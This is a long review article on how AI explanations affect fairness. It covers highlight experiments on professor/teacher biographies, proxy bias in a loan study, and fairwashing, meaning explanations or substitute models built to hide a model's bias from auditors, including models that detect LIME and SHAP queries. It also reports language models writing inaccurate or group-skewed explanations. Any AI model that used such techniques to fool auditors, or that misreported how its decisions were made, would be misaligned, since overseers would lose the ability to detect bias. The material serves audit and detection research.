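Each group made about 600 decisions about female professors and 600 about male professors. Without highlights, participants wrongly demoted women about 248 times and men about 131 times, a total of 379. With gendered highlights, the figures were about 220 and 161, a total of 381. The gap between women and men halved, while the total number of wrongful demotions stayed almost the same.

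The two changes behind this result are only marginally significant when tested separately (p = 0.083 for women and p = 0.078 for men). The change in the gap combines them, so the evidence for it is stronger. It is about 2.6 standard errors by a rough calculation that treats every decision as independent, and chance would rarely produce a change that large. The increase with task-relevant highlights is only 1.3 standard errors by the same calculation and could easily be due to chance. The contrast between the two kinds of highlighting, 24.1 points against 9.7, is the best supported of the three findings.

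With task-relevant highlights, participants mistook female professors for teachers as often as they did without highlights. They made this mistake less often for male professors, which widened the gap between the two. They also mistook more teachers for professors. This error rate rose from 58.9% without highlights to 67.0% for male teachers, and from 39.9% to 47.1% for female teachers. Both increases are significant, but they are similar in size, so the gender disparity in this type of error barely changed, from 19.0 to 19.9 points. With gendered highlights, it was 16.2 points.

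Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that task-relevant highlights reinforced stereotypes. This fits the decisions about men, but not the increase in female teachers mistaken for professors. Participants generally preferred to correct "teacher" to "professor" rather than the reverse, even for the two people the AI had classified against the stereotype. Highlighted words such as "faculty" and "phd" may have strengthened this tendency by making a biography look more academic.

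The parity ratio shows a similar pattern if "professor" is treated as the favourable decision. Half of the women and half of the men in the 12 biographies were professors, so fully accurate decisions would give a ratio of 1. Calculated from the error rates, the ratio is 0.72 without highlights, 0.71 with task-relevant highlights and 0.81 with gendered ones. A regulator who applied the four-fifths rule would flag the first two sets of decisions and pass the third, even though the third set is no more accurate than the decisions made without highlights.

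### Whether equal errors are fairer

Gendered highlights made the decisions fairer on the measure that Schoeffer and colleagues chose, which is how evenly the burden of misclassification falls on men and women. A professor whom a recruitment system misclassifies as a teacher may never see a suitable job advertisement. Without highlights, female professors were almost twice as likely as male professors to be misclassified this way. If people cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, some errors are unavoidable, and it is hard to justify letting most of them fall on the group that the AI already disadvantages.

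The opposite answer considers individuals rather than group totals. With gendered highlights, participants made about 30 more wrong decisions about male professors, and nothing about those men's work justified the difference. Participants had become more willing to label women as professors and men as teachers, whatever their real occupations. A man who loses an opportunity this way has grounds for complaint even if the group totals look better. Slightly more than half of the narrowing in the gender gap came from additional errors about men.

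De-Arteaga, one of the researchers, seems to lean towards this second view. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a short University of Texas summary, Gallaga quotes her as saying that the explanations don't "lead humans to make better quality decisions or fairer decisions". The paper says that gendered highlights fostered distributive fairness, but stresses that they did so by shifting errors. The two statements are compatible if fairness means equal error rates in the paper and better treatment of individuals in the quotation.

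Which view is right depends partly on how much harm the errors do. If a recruiter uses the labels to decide who sees an advertisement, a wrong label does each person little harm, and spreading the errors evenly seems a reasonable goal. But when a judge uses a prediction to decide who goes to prison, few people would accept more wrongful detentions in one group as a remedy for those in another.

A practical objection also applies on either view. The shift reduced the disparity only because the AI's mistakes were in the direction participants expected. Suppose a developer had already corrected the model, so that participants mistook 30% of both female and male professors for teachers. If gendered highlights then moved the error rates by the same 5 points as in the experiment, the rates would become 25% for women and 35% for men, creating a 10-point gap.

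Real models do not always disadvantage the group that readers expect. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, most of the language models it tested chose women slightly more often than men for promotions, university places and loans. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) had language models choose between pairs of job candidates in 177 occupations and also found an advantage for women. This advantage was larger in models trained to follow instructions (coefficient of 0.12) than in base models, which lack this training (0.03). If a recruiter saw "she" highlighted, assumed that the model was marking women down and corrected for it, the correction would increase women's advantage.

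### From perceived fairness to overrides

For several years, researchers studied how explanations affect the perceived fairness of AI before connecting this work to decisions. In *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) took the perspective of the person affected. They wrote fictional cases in which a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, froze their bank account, or moved them off an overbooked flight. Each explanation used one of four styles: it listed the influence of each input, stated what would have changed the outcome, described a similar past customer, or gave statistics for people in the same category, such as age or gender.

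In interviews, 19 people discussed the cases aloud. Some objected to any judgement based on statistics about other people, and the paper takes its title from one such remark. Others accepted a refusal if the person could have acted differently. Two online experiments then measured the effect of explanation style. In one, 325 participants each saw a single style or no explanation, and the style made little difference to how just they found the decisions. In the other, 65 participants saw all four styles for the same person and gave lower ratings to explanations based on a similar past customer, especially compared with counterfactual ones. People may need to compare explanations before they notice what one leaves out, and a loan officer who uses the same system every day has no other explanations to compare.

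Dodge and colleagues adapted the four styles to real predictions about reoffending. Each participant rated the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. For two of the six, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction. Participants rated these two as less fair, and the difference was clearest when a counterfactual explanation stated outright that the defendant would have received a different prediction if he had been white.

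But this depended on what participants already believed. About a third thought using race to predict crime was fair or had no strong view, and the statement about race did not lower their ratings in the same way. Similarly, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) cites a finding that people with little awareness of gender stereotypes are more likely to trust gender-biased systems. So an explanation that shows a protected feature may prompt one decision-maker to object but not another.

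Unlike these earlier studies, the biography experiment recorded decisions as well as ratings, so Schoeffer and colleagues could compare the two. Participants who saw task-relevant highlights rated the AI's fairness 3.53 out of 5 on average, while those who saw gendered highlights rated it 2.54. The gap is about one standard deviation, which is large for a study of this kind. Yet both groups received the same recommendations about the same people, including six mistakes.

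Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire, because one of its three statements was directly about the highlighted words, which were the only thing that differed between the groups. The researchers put that statement last so that it would not influence the answers to the other two.

Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations on average, and those who gave the highest overrode 31%, a difference of about 5 percentage points for each point on the rating scale. The average ratings of the study's two groups were one point apart, so perceived fairness could account for the whole difference of 4.5 percentage points in how often they overrode the AI.

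The fairness ratings are much less useful for judging the quality of the overrides. Among participants who saw gendered highlights, corrective overrides (rejecting wrong recommendations) and detrimental overrides (rejecting right ones) both became more common as ratings fell, at about the same rate. An employer that surveyed its recruiters could learn from low ratings that they were likely to overrule the system often, but not whether they were doing so in the right cases.

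It is also unclear whether low ratings caused the overrides. Random assignment shows that the choice of highlighted words changed both the ratings and how often people overrode the AI. Within each group, however, the link between ratings and overrides is only a correlation, and participants gave their ratings after making all 14 decisions. Someone who disagreed with many recommendations because the biographies seemed to support a different answer might have concluded afterwards that the AI was biased. To test whether perceived fairness affects overrides, researchers would have to change it while keeping the explanations the same, for example by telling some participants that an independent audit had found the model fair.

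### Why "the AI does not use gender" is a poor test

Participants seem to have treated the AI's use of gendered words as a sign that it was unfair, and their absence as reassurance. Computer scientists call the underlying principle fairness through unawareness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) defines a system as fair in this sense if it does not explicitly use protected features such as gender. The principle is intuitive and resembles legal rules against basing decisions on such features, but meeting it is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair outcomes.

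Recommendations can follow a gender stereotype even when the explanation highlights no gendered words. In the experiment, the task-relevant model had no access to "she", "wife" or any other word on the gendered list, yet it misclassified three of the four female professors as teachers. The researchers chose those biographies, so the example doesn't show how common such errors are. Other inputs can act as proxies for gender, and a developer can even build an explanation that hides the use of a protected feature behind those inputs.

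Removing the protected feature from a model often helps only a little. When the Manhattan Institute deleted the gender field from the candidate profiles, the difference between women and men shrank but did not disappear, probably because the models could still infer gender from first names. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tried the same approach in four policy settings:

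| Setting | Effect of removing the protected feature |
|---|---|
| Funding for school projects | Somewhat fairer, but disparities remained |
| Support for students | Somewhat fairer, but disparities remained and the model became less precise |
| Housing safety | No effect on fairness or accuracy |
| Mental health of inmates | Somewhat less fair on average |

A model with equal results for women and men overall can still penalise people for how closely they match a gender norm. *Social Norm Bias* (2021) examined models that predict occupations from biographies, after developers had applied methods to make them fairer between groups. The predictions could still depend on how well a person's biography fitted the norms for their gender. For example, such a model might favour a woman who writes in a stereotypically masculine way over an equally qualified woman who doesn't, and comparing average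 results for women and men would not reveal this.

Using a protected feature can also make outcomes fairer, as the result for inmates' mental health shows, where the model became less fair without race. Suppose that, among defendants with three previous arrests, 40% of men and 20% of women reoffend. If the two groups are the same size, a model that ignores gender estimates the risk at 30% for everyone. A court that detains people with a risk above 25% will detain all of the women, although their true risk is below the threshold. If the model uses gender, it estimates 20% for women, and the court releases them but still detains the men.

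Schoeffer and colleagues cite several real cases in which using protected features benefits women or Black people. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that removing such features can make a model less accurate without making it any fairer. In many settings, however, the law does not allow their use.

An explanation of the model that uses gender would show the court that gender had affected the estimate. A judge who reacted as the participants did might distrust the prediction for that reason, even though using gender made it fairer to women. The judge might then override the prediction and detain a woman whom the model had correctly classified as low-risk.

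Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants became more accepting of race or gender as an input after researchers told them that it made the model more accurate or its error rates more equal. A feature-based explanation gives neither piece of information. It shows that the model used the word "she" in this case, but not whether women would do better or worse if the model ignored it.

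### Laypeople and professional recruiters

The participants in the biography experiment had no training in hiring and could earn at most £0.70 in bonuses. Professionals might read the same highlights differently. A university recruiter, for example, would probably know better how a professor's biography differs from a teacher's, so might find more of the AI's real mistakes. Someone who is harmed by a wrong decision, such as a lender who loses money on a default, might also be less willing to reject advice just because it looks unfair.

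Some evidence suggests that recruiters can improve on a biased system. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) used data from a real recruitment platform to compare candidate lists produced by recruiters searching CVs by hand, by an AI that matched candidates to jobs, and by the two combined. Recruiters produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's alone, and more deliberation led to fairer lists. The study didn't test explanations, so it can't show whether highlighted words would have helped or distracted the recruiters.

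It is also unclear whether explanations encourage this kind of deliberation. Participants in the biography experiment took about 12.5 minutes with highlights and 10 minutes without. But those with highlights also had to answer the questions about fairness, which could explain much of the difference.

Participants in the experiment saw either only gendered or only task-relevant words highlighted in all 14 biographies, but an ordinary model would often highlight "she" along with "research" and "students". A reader might overlook the gendered word, or decide that the relevant ones justify the recommendation. In the Airbnb experiment, where race was one of 21 facts about each listing, participants did not correct for its influence. The two studies also differ in task, incentives and other ways, so they do not establish that the mix of features caused the different results. An experiment could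 test this by gradually adding task-relevant highlights to the gendered ones while keeping the recommendations fixed.

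## Bias that the explanation does not show

In the biography experiment, participants distrusted the AI when they saw words such as "she" and "wife" highlighted. If a model never receives a person's gender, its explanations contain no such cue. The model can still treat women worse by relying on a proxy for gender, and even an accurate explanation would then show only the proxy.

### A penalty for attending a women's college

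Suppose a lender has records on equal numbers of women and men, and 40% of the women and 60% of the men repaid on time. The records list each borrower's college. About 40% of the graduates of a women's college repaid on time, compared with 50% of the graduates of a mixed college with as many women as men. A model trained on these records will rate graduates of the women's college as a worse risk, even though the records don't include gender.

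This penalty does not affect women who attended the mixed college. They get the same scores as their male classmates, so an auditor who compared women and men from that college would find no difference.

If the model rejects a loan application from a graduate of Bryn Mawr, a women's college, a feature-based explanation might show a long red bar next to the college's name. The bar is accurate, because the college lowered her score and gender played no part in the calculation. But a loan officer who does not know that Bryn Mawr is a women's college may assume the bar reflects the college's quality. A counterfactual explanation has the same weakness. It might correctly state that she would have got the loan if she had attended a different college.

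Goyal and colleagues also give postcodes as a proxy for race and the length of a credit history as a proxy for age. The second proxy is harder to judge, because a long credit history is also legitimate evidence that someone repays their debts.

### The loan experiment

Goyal and colleagues compared direct and proxy bias by asking 350 people to predict whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. Each profile showed five facts, such as the size of the loan and the borrower's occupation, plus either gender or college. US law bars lenders from considering gender, so the original loan records did not include it. The researchers assigned a gender to each borrower so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. For the profiles that showed college, they assigned colleges to match the genders. All of them were liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, so participants had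 no good reason to think the women's colleges were worse.

The AI models were logistic regressions, which calculate a weighted sum of the inputs. The bars accurately showed inputs' contributions to that sum, but they were incomplete because participants saw only five of the 14 facts that the models used from the loan records.

The AI's parity ratio was 0.67 in every set of ten profiles. Of the participants, 206 saw explanations and 144 did not. After the first ten profiles, both groups rated the AI's fairness and then read a bias disclosure, which gave the AI's acceptance rates for women and men and stated that decision-makers should follow the four-fifths rule.

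About half of the participants who saw colleges also received a correlation disclosure, a chart showing how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The rest learned only that AI can discriminate through proxies, for example by using postcode in place of race. Everyone then judged ten more profiles.

The table shows the estimated changes, with those in acceptance rates given in percentage points. A dagger marks results that remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

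| What changed | Feature shown | Women accepted | Men accepted | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations added | Gender | −13 † | −4 | −0.13 † |
| Explanations added | College | −7 † | 0 | −0.10 † |
| Bias disclosure, no explanations | Gender | +6 | 0 | +0.09 |
| Bias disclosure, no explanations | College | +3 | +1 | +0.04 |
| Bias and correlation disclosure, no explanations | College | +8 | +1 | +0.06 |
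| Bias disclosure, with explanations | Gender | +8 † | +2 | +0.09 |
| Bias disclosure, with explanations | College | +7 † | 0 | +0.10 † |
| Bias and correlation disclosure, with explanations | College | +10 † | −3 | +0.16 † |

### Explanations without disclosure

Explanations helped participants notice the bias only when it was direct. Participants who saw a bar for gender rated the AI's fairness 0.89 points lower, on a five-point scale, than those who saw the borrower's gender but no bars. When the profiles showed colleges, explanations had no significant effect on fairness ratings, but they raised ratings of the AI's predictability by 0.69 points. Participants therefore felt they understood the model better without noticing its bias.

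In both cases, explanations led participants to accept fewer women, while their acceptance of men did not change significantly. The estimated drop was larger when participants could see the gender bar, so noticing the bias did not prevent it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise the AI's predictions, and Wang and colleagues suggested the same for the Airbnb bids.

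Participants' written reasons fit this account, at least for colleges. Without explanations, participants relied on their own impressions. One had "never heard of Kenyon College", a mixed college that the model counted in the borrower's favour. With explanations, they tended to adopt the model's view. Some wrote that a graduate of a women's college had not gone to a good college, and that a graduate of a mixed college had. Participants probably took this judgement from the bars in the explanations, because the colleges had similar rankings.

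People who trusted AI more in general rated the model with proxy bias as fairer. When the bias was direct, general trust in AI had no significant effect on the ratings.

### What disclosure changed

Without explanations, disclosure did not significantly improve parity for either kind of bias. The correlation disclosure made participants more aware of the problem, lowering their fairness ratings by 0.42 points. They learned that the AI penalised some colleges, but not how much this had affected a particular borrower.

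When participants saw explanations, disclosure significantly improved parity for proxy bias. The two kinds of information complement each other because participants learn from the disclosure that the AI disadvantages women and see in the bars how much the borrower's college lowered the score. For direct bias, disclosure led participants to accept significantly more women, but the improvement in parity was not significant after the correction (p = 0.046).

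Some participants still could not use the information. One suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to recognise discrimination in the chart. Others forgot which colleges were mixed. Interfaces could avoid this problem by displaying the bias for each case. A few participants deferred to the AI anyway, and one wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

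Participants who received both explanations and disclosure made decisions about as fair as participants who received neither. The parity ratio differed by +0.01 for direct bias. For proxy bias, it differed by −0.03 with the bias disclosure alone and +0.03 with both disclosures. None of these differences was significant. Disclosure therefore made up for the harm done by the explanations, but there is no good evidence that it did more. For this reason, Goyal and colleagues do not recommend the combination to make outcomes fairer, although they think disclosure may help if an organisation is going to show explanations anyway.

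It is also unclear whether disclosure works better with explanations than without. For proxy bias, the two disclosures together raised the parity ratio by 0.16 with explanations and by 0.06 without. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the difference between these effects at about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The groups without explanations were also smaller, which made a real improvement there harder to detect.

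### Accuracy, neutral answers and repetition

Explanations raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points for direct bias and 2 points for proxy bias. These gains don't clearly make up for the loss of parity, because they partly reflect how the researchers constructed the data. The researchers had invented the genders and colleges, so they could not treat the original repayment records as the right answers. Instead, they estimated each borrower's probability of repaying on time, taking the invented feature into account.

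For example, suppose that half of all borrowers repay on time, and that the rest of a borrower's profile also suggests an even chance. The estimated chance of repayment is then 40% for a woman and 60% for a man. Rejecting the woman has a 60% chance of counting as correct, and so does accepting the man. Participants could therefore score higher by following the AI's gender bias more closely. Even someone who predicted every outcome perfectly would accept 40% of women and 60% of men in such data, and fail the four-fifths rule.

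If women really repaid less often, a lender would have to trade accuracy against parity. But if the gap came from biased records, the gain in accuracy would only mean that decisions matched those records more closely.

Another weakness is that the researchers counted "neutral" answers as agreement with the AI. If the AI had predicted late repayment and the bars made a participant answer "neutral" about a woman they would otherwise have accepted, the results recorded a rejection. This may have exaggerated the harm from explanations. It may also have hidden some of the benefit of disclosure, because many participants who recognised the penalty for women's colleges still chose "neutral" or agreed with the AI. The coding is defensible if it is meant to represent an officer who follows the AI when in doubt, but it does not distinguish doubt from agreement.

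No group judged the second set of profiles without a disclosure, so part of the change between the two sets could come from practice or from the survey after the first set, which asked everyone whether the AI was fair across genders. The disclosure also gave participants a target of 80%, so some may have accepted more women to meet it.

The participants without explanations had the same practice, survey and target, but their parity ratio rose by only 0.04 to 0.09. These factors therefore probably do not account for the whole increase of 0.16, unless practice particularly helped people who saw explanations, for example by teaching them to discount the bars.

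The proxy for gender was unusually easy to isolate. Attendance at a women's college had a correlation of at least 0.27 with gender, while no other numerical feature had one above 0.014. In real lending data, the bias may be spread over many weaker proxies, and a chart of colleges would show only part of it.

### Explanations built to hide bias

The explanations in the loan experiment were honest, but a company can also choose an explanation that makes a biased model look fair. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) gave this practice its name and defined it as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They showed it was feasible by finding simple sets of rules that gave mostly the same answers as a complex model but looked fairer.

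One complex model predicted whether people had a high income, and its rates of favourable predictions for women and men differed by 13 percentage points. The researchers found simple rules that matched 91% of the model's predictions but had a gap of only about 6 points. A tool that ranks inputs by importance placed gender second in the original model and last in the simple rules. Another model, which predicted reoffending, had a gap of 17 points between racial groups. The simple rules for that model had a gap of 8 points, but they matched only 75% of its predictions.

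A common measure of how good such an explanation is is fidelity, the share of its predictions that match the model's. High fidelity offers little protection against hidden bias, because a small number of mismatches can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose a model accepts 250 of 500 men and 185 of 500 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. A set of rules meant to explain the model gives the same answers, except that it accepts 35 of the women the model rejected. The rules match 96.5% of the model's decisions, but they accept 220 women, which makes the gap appear to be only 6 points.

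An explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead when features are correlated. If every woman in a dataset had attended a women's college and no man had, the rules "reject women" and "reject graduates of women's colleges" would reject the same people. An explanation that named only the college would always match the model's output, even if the model used gender directly.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether such explanations could mislead people with relevant knowledge. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to decide whether defendants could safely be released on bail. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous time in jail and failures to appear in court. The researchers built a model that used race and gender but not the two facts the students wanted. In the main test,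 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two preferred facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
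| An explanation with the two preferred facts but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but chance is unlikely to explain such large differences. Warning the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, did not prevent the effect. In a follow-up, six other students from the original 47 could explore several explanations of the model, including how it treated different races and genders, and only one trusted the model.

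A dishonest developer can also hide a model's bias from LIME and SHAP. Both methods query the model with artificially altered profiles, and the developer can make it respond differently to these than to real people. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) tested this on data about crime and lending. They built models that based their decisions about real cases entirely on race or gender, but the explanations pointed to harmless features.

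These studies did not measure decisions about individuals. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2022) conjectured in *On the Relationship Between Explanations, Fairness Perceptions, and Decisions* that people who wrongly believe an AI is fair will follow its advice when they should not. Their later biography experiment gives this some support, since the group that rated the AI as fairer overrode it less often.

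### Detecting misleading explanations

A loan officer who sees one applicant at a time has little chance of detecting fairwashing. An auditor who can compare an explanation with many of the model's decisions has more evidence, but can still miss it. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that misleading explanations could still match decisions closely when applied to new people, and even to other models. An auditor therefore cannot expose fairwashing just by checking whether an explanation matches the model's decisions about new people.

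A more promising test compares fidelity between groups. In the example with 35 mismatches, the rules match every decision about men but only 93% of those about women. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues developed a detector based on such differences in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022). They found that the differences were significantly larger in fairwashed explanations than in honest ones, and that the detector still worked against an adversary who knew about it and tried to evade it.

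No detector is likely to catch every case. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that researchers have since shown detecting fairwashing to be NP-hard under certain assumptions, meaning that no known method can solve every instance efficiently. The 2022 detector could still work well on the explanations that companies actually produce. The review also reports that fairwashing remains possible even when a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations produced afterwards and does not inspect the model directly.

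Auditors can also ignore the explanations and measure the decisions themselves, but a company can manipulate this audit too, for example by supplying an unrepresentative sample of cases. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines how well statistical tests detect such samples, and describes an arms race between companies that fake compliance and auditors who try to catch them.

A company might also give the auditor access to a fairer model than the one it uses for its customers. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who relies only on access the company controls cannot detect a substitute model that passes the fairness test. The auditor needs a second source, such as the results ordinary users see.

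The second source does not have to be perfect. In a test on census data, the researchers inferred gender from names with 94.2% accuracy and detected manipulation 70% of the time by cross-checking 127 of 750 queries. The auditor would expect about 7 mismatches in 127 checks from errors in the inferred genders alone, and about 19 if the company had also altered 10% of its answers. The auditor must estimate the error rate independently, because the company could inflate it to hide the manipulation.

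Even an honest audit result may not last, since the company can change its model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far a company could then widen the gap in acceptance rates if it kept the same answers for everyone the auditor had checked. The increase it can achieve is at least

(N − B) ÷ s

where N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number the auditor can check, and s is the size of the larger group. Suppose a model accepts 250 of 500 women and 250 of 500 men. The company could widen the gap by rejecting the 250 accepted women and accepting the 250 rejected men, so N is 500. If the auditor checks 100 people, the company can still create a gap of at least 80 percentage points. If the auditor checks 400, the figure falls to 20 points.

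This is a worst case, in which the company wants as large a gap as possible and can change any unchecked decision. When Verma and colleagues ran the same test with ordinary machine learning models, which cannot change individual decisions so freely, the gap widened less than the formula predicts. Larger audits reduced it further but did not eliminate it.

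## Explanations of unequal quality for different groups

An honest lender can run LIME or SHAP in the same way on every application and still get less accurate explanations for women than for men. Suppose each extra year of credit history lowers the model's estimated risk of default by 4 percentage points for men, but does so for women only up to five years. LIME fits a straight line to the model's output for similar applicants, which works well for men. For a woman with exactly five years of history, the line averages the slopes before and after that point, so the explanation shows a benefit of about 2 points a year, even though a sixth year would not lower her estimated risk.

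### Measuring the gap

Fidelity, or how often an explanation matches the AI's answer, is usually an average over everyone. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, calculated it separately for each group. An invented example with 1,000 loan applicants shows why this matters:

| | Applicants | Explanation matches the AI | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
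| Men | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Women | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 910 | 91% |

A developer could truthfully report a fidelity of 91% even though the explanation is wrong for one woman in four. Balagopalan and colleagues measure this problem by the difference in fidelity between the groups (here 20 points) and by how far the worst-served group falls below the average (here 16 points).

Unequal fidelity can also hide an AI's bias, as in fairwashing, but without anyone intending it. Suppose the AI accepts 480 of the men (60%) and 80 of the women (40%). Among the 40 men with a mismatch, the errors cancel out, so the explanations also imply that 60% of men are accepted. Among the 50 women with a mismatch, the explanations turn 40 refusals into acceptances and 10 acceptances into refusals. They therefore imply that the AI accepts 110 women, or 55%, and a gap of 20 points looks like one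 of 5. Balagopalan and colleagues proved the general rule:

gap implied by the explanations − true gap = average error for men − average error for women

In the example, 5 − 20 = 0 − 15.

### The first audits

Balagopalan and colleagues tested four explanation methods on data about income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. When LIME explained a neural network trained on the income data, its fidelity differed by 20.6 points between women and men. The difference was 2.4 points for a logistic regression, which is much closer to the weighted sum that LIME fits. SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used every input, because its contributions add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to some of the inputs, as designers often do to keep a display readable.

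The larger group sometimes had the worst explanations. In the income data, the published figures imply that this group was men, who make up about two-thirds of the dataset. Explanation quality could also differ between groups when the model itself was fair. One model that predicted deaths in intensive care gave women and men nearly equal rates of positive predictions, but the fidelity of a decision tree built to explain it differed between the two groups by 8.1 points on a measure based on how cases are ranked.

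In the same year, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured three properties besides fidelity in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*: stability (whether similar people get similar explanations), consistency (whether repeated runs give the same explanation for the same person) and sparsity (how few inputs the explanation relies on). A gap in sparsity is not necessarily a fault, since the model may really use more inputs for one group.

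One study compared groups in 162 combinations of dataset, model, explanation method and measure, and found a significant gap in 30 (18.5%). Chance alone would produce about eight. However, each comparison used five random splits of the same dataset, which are not independent, so the true number is uncertain.

### Why gaps arise

An obvious suspect is sparse data: the model sees few women, learns little about them and behaves erratically in their cases. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, tested this and three other causes on simulated data, using LIME. These were the largest fidelity gaps they found, all for neural networks:

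| Problem in the data | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|
| The group is small | 1.6 points |
| The model lacks a relevant input | 1.6 points |
| The group's records are unrepresentative | 4.5 points |
| An input predicts the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 points |

A disadvantaged group's small share of the training data had little effect on the gap in explanation quality if the data were otherwise representative. When the model did not use group membership, the gap was 0.19 points whether the group made up 5% or 50% of the data. A lender with few female customers is therefore less likely to have a problem with unequal explanations than one whose records contain no women with low incomes.

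The gap in explanation quality was largest, at 27.6 points, when features predicted the outcome differently for each group and the model had no data on group membership. With that data, the gap was 5.9 points. Removing gender from a model can therefore make its explanations less equal in quality, at least in an extreme simulated case. In real income data, where working hours predicted income differently for women and men, the gaps ranged from 4.6 to 7.8 points across models.

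In the simulation, the gap in the AI's accuracy between the groups grew along with the gap in explanation fidelity. One group may therefore face both more wrong recommendations and less faithful explanations, where decision-makers most need to spot mistakes.

### Gender gaps in six methods

The early audits used tables of data and fairly simple models. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) applied six explanation methods to five language models that process text: BERT, TinyBERT, FairBERTa, RoBERTa-large and GPT-2. The methods were LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to tiny changes in its input.

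Two of the four datasets contained pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he", and the model had to identify the gender. A third used similar pairs, but the task was to detect stereotypes. The fourth was the COMPAS data on reoffending, rewritten as short lines of text.

Seven measures covered three properties. Four tested faithfulness, for example by deleting the words the explanation ranked highest and recording how far the model's confidence fell. Two tested complexity, meaning how many words the explanation relied on and how concentrated the weight was. The last tested how much an explanation changed when the input changed slightly.

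Of 5,040 runs, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between male and female texts. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. The shares that met both conditions varied little between methods:

| Explanation method | Runs with a significant gap of at least 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients × input | 60% |
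| SHAP | 59% |
| LIME | 57% |
| Gradient | 51% |
| Gradient × input | 51% |
| Integrated gradients | 49% |

These shares do not mean that women get worse explanations in most real decisions, because explanations for men sometimes scored worse and about 58% of the runs came from identifying gender, a task the researchers expected to produce the largest gaps. On the COMPAS data, the closest to a real decision, 45% of runs had a gap of at least 0.2 standard deviations in sensitivity to small changes, and 27% had a gap that large in the number of inputs used. The men and women in that dataset had different records, which could account for some of these gaps.

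Dhaini and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on the paired sentences, which are perfectly balanced by gender. More than 80% of these runs still showed significant gaps, and they conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the problem. But a model trained on balanced data can still treat the genders differently. For example, it could solve the task by detecting only female words and predicting "male" when there are none. Deleting "he" would then hardly affect its confidence, and the explanation would score badly for men because of how the model works.

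### Explanations written by language models

Companies increasingly use language models to turn SHAP charts into a few readable paragraphs, and the quality of this text can also differ between groups. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, studied this step with data on credit, employment, school performance and law school admission. From each dataset, they selected 100 people with unfavourable predictions and had five language models explain each case using the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. Another language model extracted the claims in each explanation, and the researchers compared these with the SHAP values.

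Some texts reversed the effect of an input. In the employment data, the AI predicted who would leave the company, and in the scenario those employees were refused a promotion. Having one to five years of experience counted in an employee's favour, but OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini presented it as a reason for the refusal in 37 of 39 cases, apparently on the assumption that longer experience is better. Among women, 53% had this much experience, compared with 26% of men. As a result, the text correctly stated whether the most important input counted for or against the employee for only 37% of women and 70% of men.

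To find the cause of these gaps, the researchers also hid the protected features from the language model, or swapped them while keeping everything else the same. Changing these features had little effect on errors of fact, because those errors came from other inputs that were distributed unequally across groups. The two most accurate models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant group gaps of this kind.

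The texts did differ between groups in content and tone, and the group label affected these gaps. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could see race, it added a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role to 38% of its texts for non-white law school applicants and 12% of those for white applicants. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white cut their figure to 10%. The texts were limited to 250 words, so the disclaimers left less room for explanation. Texts for non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the less important inputs when race was visible and 28% when it was hidden. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than girls in the school data, and the difference disappeared when it could not see their sex.

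Only the two most accurate models with the protected features hidden showed no significant differences between groups. With 100 people per dataset, the tests could have missed smaller differences.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) examined explanations that language models write without a SHAP chart. Each of 80 prompts described a person and a decision about hiring, medical care, credit or criminal justice, and asked the model to justify the decision. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the person's name or another sign of their group. Five models produced 400 pairs of explanations. Veldanda compared them for length, number of distinct reasons, tone, hedging, reading level, variety of vocabulary and technical terms. An eighth measure was how much an explanation changed when the model had to justify the opposite decision.

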